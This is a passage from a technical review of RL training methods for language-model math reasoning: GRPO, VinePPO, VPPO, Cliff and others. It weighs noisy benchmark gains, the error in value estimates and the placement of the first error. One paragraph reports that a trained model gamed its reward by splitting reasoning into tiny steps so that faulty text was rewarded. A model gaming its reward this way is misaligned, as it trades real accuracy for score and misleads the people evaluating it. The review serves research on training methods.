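In five training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 0.9 points. Deng and colleagues generated only one answer per question, so a few answers can change the averages a lot. One question on AIME 2024 changes the score on that test by 3.3 points and the overall average by 0.7 points.

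The largest gain, on the three-billion-parameter model, comes entirely from five more correct answers on AMC, a small benchmark. That model's scores on the other four benchmarks fell slightly overall. On the three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench), the average change across all five Qwen runs is −0.1 points. These results are too noisy to show that protecting the good prefix improves accuracy.

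Sullivan and Koller take a simpler approach, dividing the push on each token by the number of responses that share the text up to that point. On real mathematics benchmarks, their correction beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The 20 comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, with five scores per pair, so chance could produce such a lead more easily than if all 20 were independent. Only two of the 15 gains are more than twice their standard error, and both come from the pair in which GRPO made the model worse than it was before training.

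The corrected models also reached their best validation accuracy in fewer than half as many updates, and that accuracy was more than 10% higher on average. However, the method doesn't isolate the effect of protecting good prefixes, because it weakens reinforcement of shared openings as much as penalties on them. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that it reduces the problem of penalized openings but doesn't solve it.

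### Weighting each step by its value

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the ideal weight for each step directly. It restarts the model from the end of each step, samples several continuations and counts how many succeed. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

In one of their examples, the model has to find a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. Its chance of success is 0.4 both at the start and after it writes that it will expand the product. The chance rises to 1.0 once it expands the product correctly, and stays there. The expansion gets an advantage of +0.6 and every other step gets zero, whereas GRPO would give all of them the same advantage.

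With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model, VinePPO's sampled value estimates were off by 0.03 on average. The error was 0.11 for the second model that PPO uses to estimate values, and 0.15 for GRPO's group mean when treated as an estimate of the value at every step. With both this model and a 1.1-billion-parameter one, VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on two mathematics datasets. Its updates were usually slower because of the extra sampling, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

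The comparison with PPO is unusually well controlled, because Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings and changed only how they estimated advantages. It shows that better weights for individual steps can improve training, but not that valid steps need protection, since VinePPO penalizes a valid step if the model does worse after it. Defenders of cancellation would also expect the gain, because if equal weighting is right on average but noisy, more accurate weights should help the model learn faster.

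### How often sampled values have the wrong sign

Estimates from a few continuations are noisy. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success from 25% to 30%, and training samples eight continuations before the step and eight after it. The estimated advantage will be positive only 48% of the time, zero 22%, and negative 31%. When it is negative, training penalizes a helpful step. With 256 continuations at each point, the sign would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

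In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimated values from eight continuations and compared them within a group. The resulting advantages often had the wrong sign for early tokens, and training did worse than GRPO with outcome reward alone. Near the start of a response, the true value is close to the model's average success rate on the question, so most of the difference between two estimates is noise. Near the end, the value is close to 0 or 1, so the final result is already a good estimate of it.

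Comparing openings within a group may explain why sampling helped Kazemnejad and colleagues but hurt here. If eight openings all have a true value of 0.25, estimates from eight continuations each will still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Dividing by that spread turns noise into advantages as large as those from real successes and failures. VinePPO instead compares the estimated value after each step with the estimate just before it in the same response. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that its average update is correct for any number of continuations, so advantages with the wrong sign slow learning without biasing it.

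Teng and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating only one value per question. They stop the model between a sixth and a half of the way through a typical response, then sample several continuations from that opening. The opening's score is the average result of all its continuations, so a late mistake in one of them doesn't decide the score. The model also sees the original question again after the opening, which lets it ignore a bad start. The relative improvement over the strongest comparison method was 3.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.2% on Llama-3.2-3B. The trained models' intermediate steps were also better, even among responses with the same final result. The method changes both how training scores the opening and how the model continues from it, so the gain can't be attributed to better scoring of openings alone.

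### Valid steps that lead nowhere

VPPO rewards validity, whereas the goal of training is a right answer. The two can conflict. If a valid step has value v and training scores it perfectly, its expected score under VPPO is

v × 1 + (1 − v) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5v

With outcome reward, the expected score would be v. VPPO therefore halves the difference in expected score between two valid steps, and the model moves half as fast from a valid opening that rarely leads to a correct answer to one that often does. With a partial score of 0.9, the difference shrinks to a tenth of what it is under outcome reward, which may be why accuracy fell at that setting.

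VPPO can also give a higher score to a step that leads to fewer right answers. An erroneous step from which the model recovers 40% of the time has an expected score of 0.4, while a valid step that never leads to a right answer has an expected score of 0.5. Choosing the valid step more often would lower accuracy, at least until the model learns to continue from it. Outcome reward would favour the erroneous step.

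The floor at zero weakens the correction further on easy questions. With the floor, a failed response can't push its own good prefix down, although successes with other openings still can. If all the options are valid and the group mean is above 0.5, the average push on an opening is

(1 − group mean) × the push it would get from outcome reward

On a question that the model solves nine times in ten, this is only about a twelfth of the push from outcome reward, compared with half for VPPO without the floor. An opening that works less well than its alternatives would therefore lose probability very slowly. The floor lowered average accuracy by 0.7 and 0.8 points on the two base models and raised it by 0.8 points on the third model, which was already instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the third model writes better prefixes, which deserve more protection. Differences this small,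 from single runs, could also be due to chance.

### Mistakes in finding the first error

A detector that places the first error too early leaves some sound steps with a full penalty, while one that places it too late rewards a mistake. Liu and colleagues set their threshold to limit late placements. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share of errors that the detector placed too late from 14.6% to 7.3%. When the detector finds no error in a wrong response, VPPO gives no partial score.

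A fixed detector can also become less useful as the model adapts to it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire good prefix, the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved text that would have belonged to a large faulty step into the rewarded part. They discouraged this by not rewarding the end of the prefix, over a length equal to that of the question. Average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%, even though the change gave some sound steps the same score as errors.

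Han and colleagues compared their teacher models with human experts on 50 right and 50 wrong responses. Given a correct reference solution, the frontier model placed the first mistake within one sentence of the experts' choice in 80% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 57% and Gemma3-27B in 52%. Despite these errors, Cliff improved mathematics scores with all three teachers. But when the teachers' own solutions no longer had to pass the checker, results with the two weaker teachers fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Without that check, Phi-4-mini trained with Gemma's judgments averaged 48.3% in mathematics, below the 49.8% it reached with GRPO.

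### Protection or weaker penalties

All the methods that spare a prefix or selected tokens also change the overall strength of the penalties. In the egg example, the penalties on all steps of the six wrong responses add up to 4.5 under GRPO, 3.75 under Cliff and 3.0 under VPPO. Models might do better because the penalties are weaker overall, regardless of which steps are penalized.

One could test whether the gain comes from protecting sound steps by cutting each wrong response at a random point and treating the text before the cut as its good prefix. If random cuts worked as well as cuts at the real error, protecting sound steps could not be the reason for the gain. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report such a test.

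Deng and colleagues came closest. They removed the penalty from the tokens their method selected, then repeated the update with the same number of tokens chosen at random. Sparing the selected tokens made right responses substantially more likely than under GRPO on all three models, while sparing random tokens made them only slightly more likely. The choice of tokens to spare therefore matters, at least for the probability of right responses after a single update. But they did not train models with randomly spared tokens to compare their accuracy. Gains in single updates don't guarantee higher accuracy, since removing all penalties in their positive-only run also made right responses more likely in most single updates but led to lower accuracy.

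Weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong responses instead gave slightly lower accuracy than GRPO. The whole deficit comes from three questions on AMC, and the weaker penalties did slightly better than GRPO on the other four benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that weaker penalties alone do not help.

Training changes that don't protect any particular step have also produced gains of similar size. Cheng and colleagues, for example, saw such a gain when they kept all the responses to a question in the same mini-batch.
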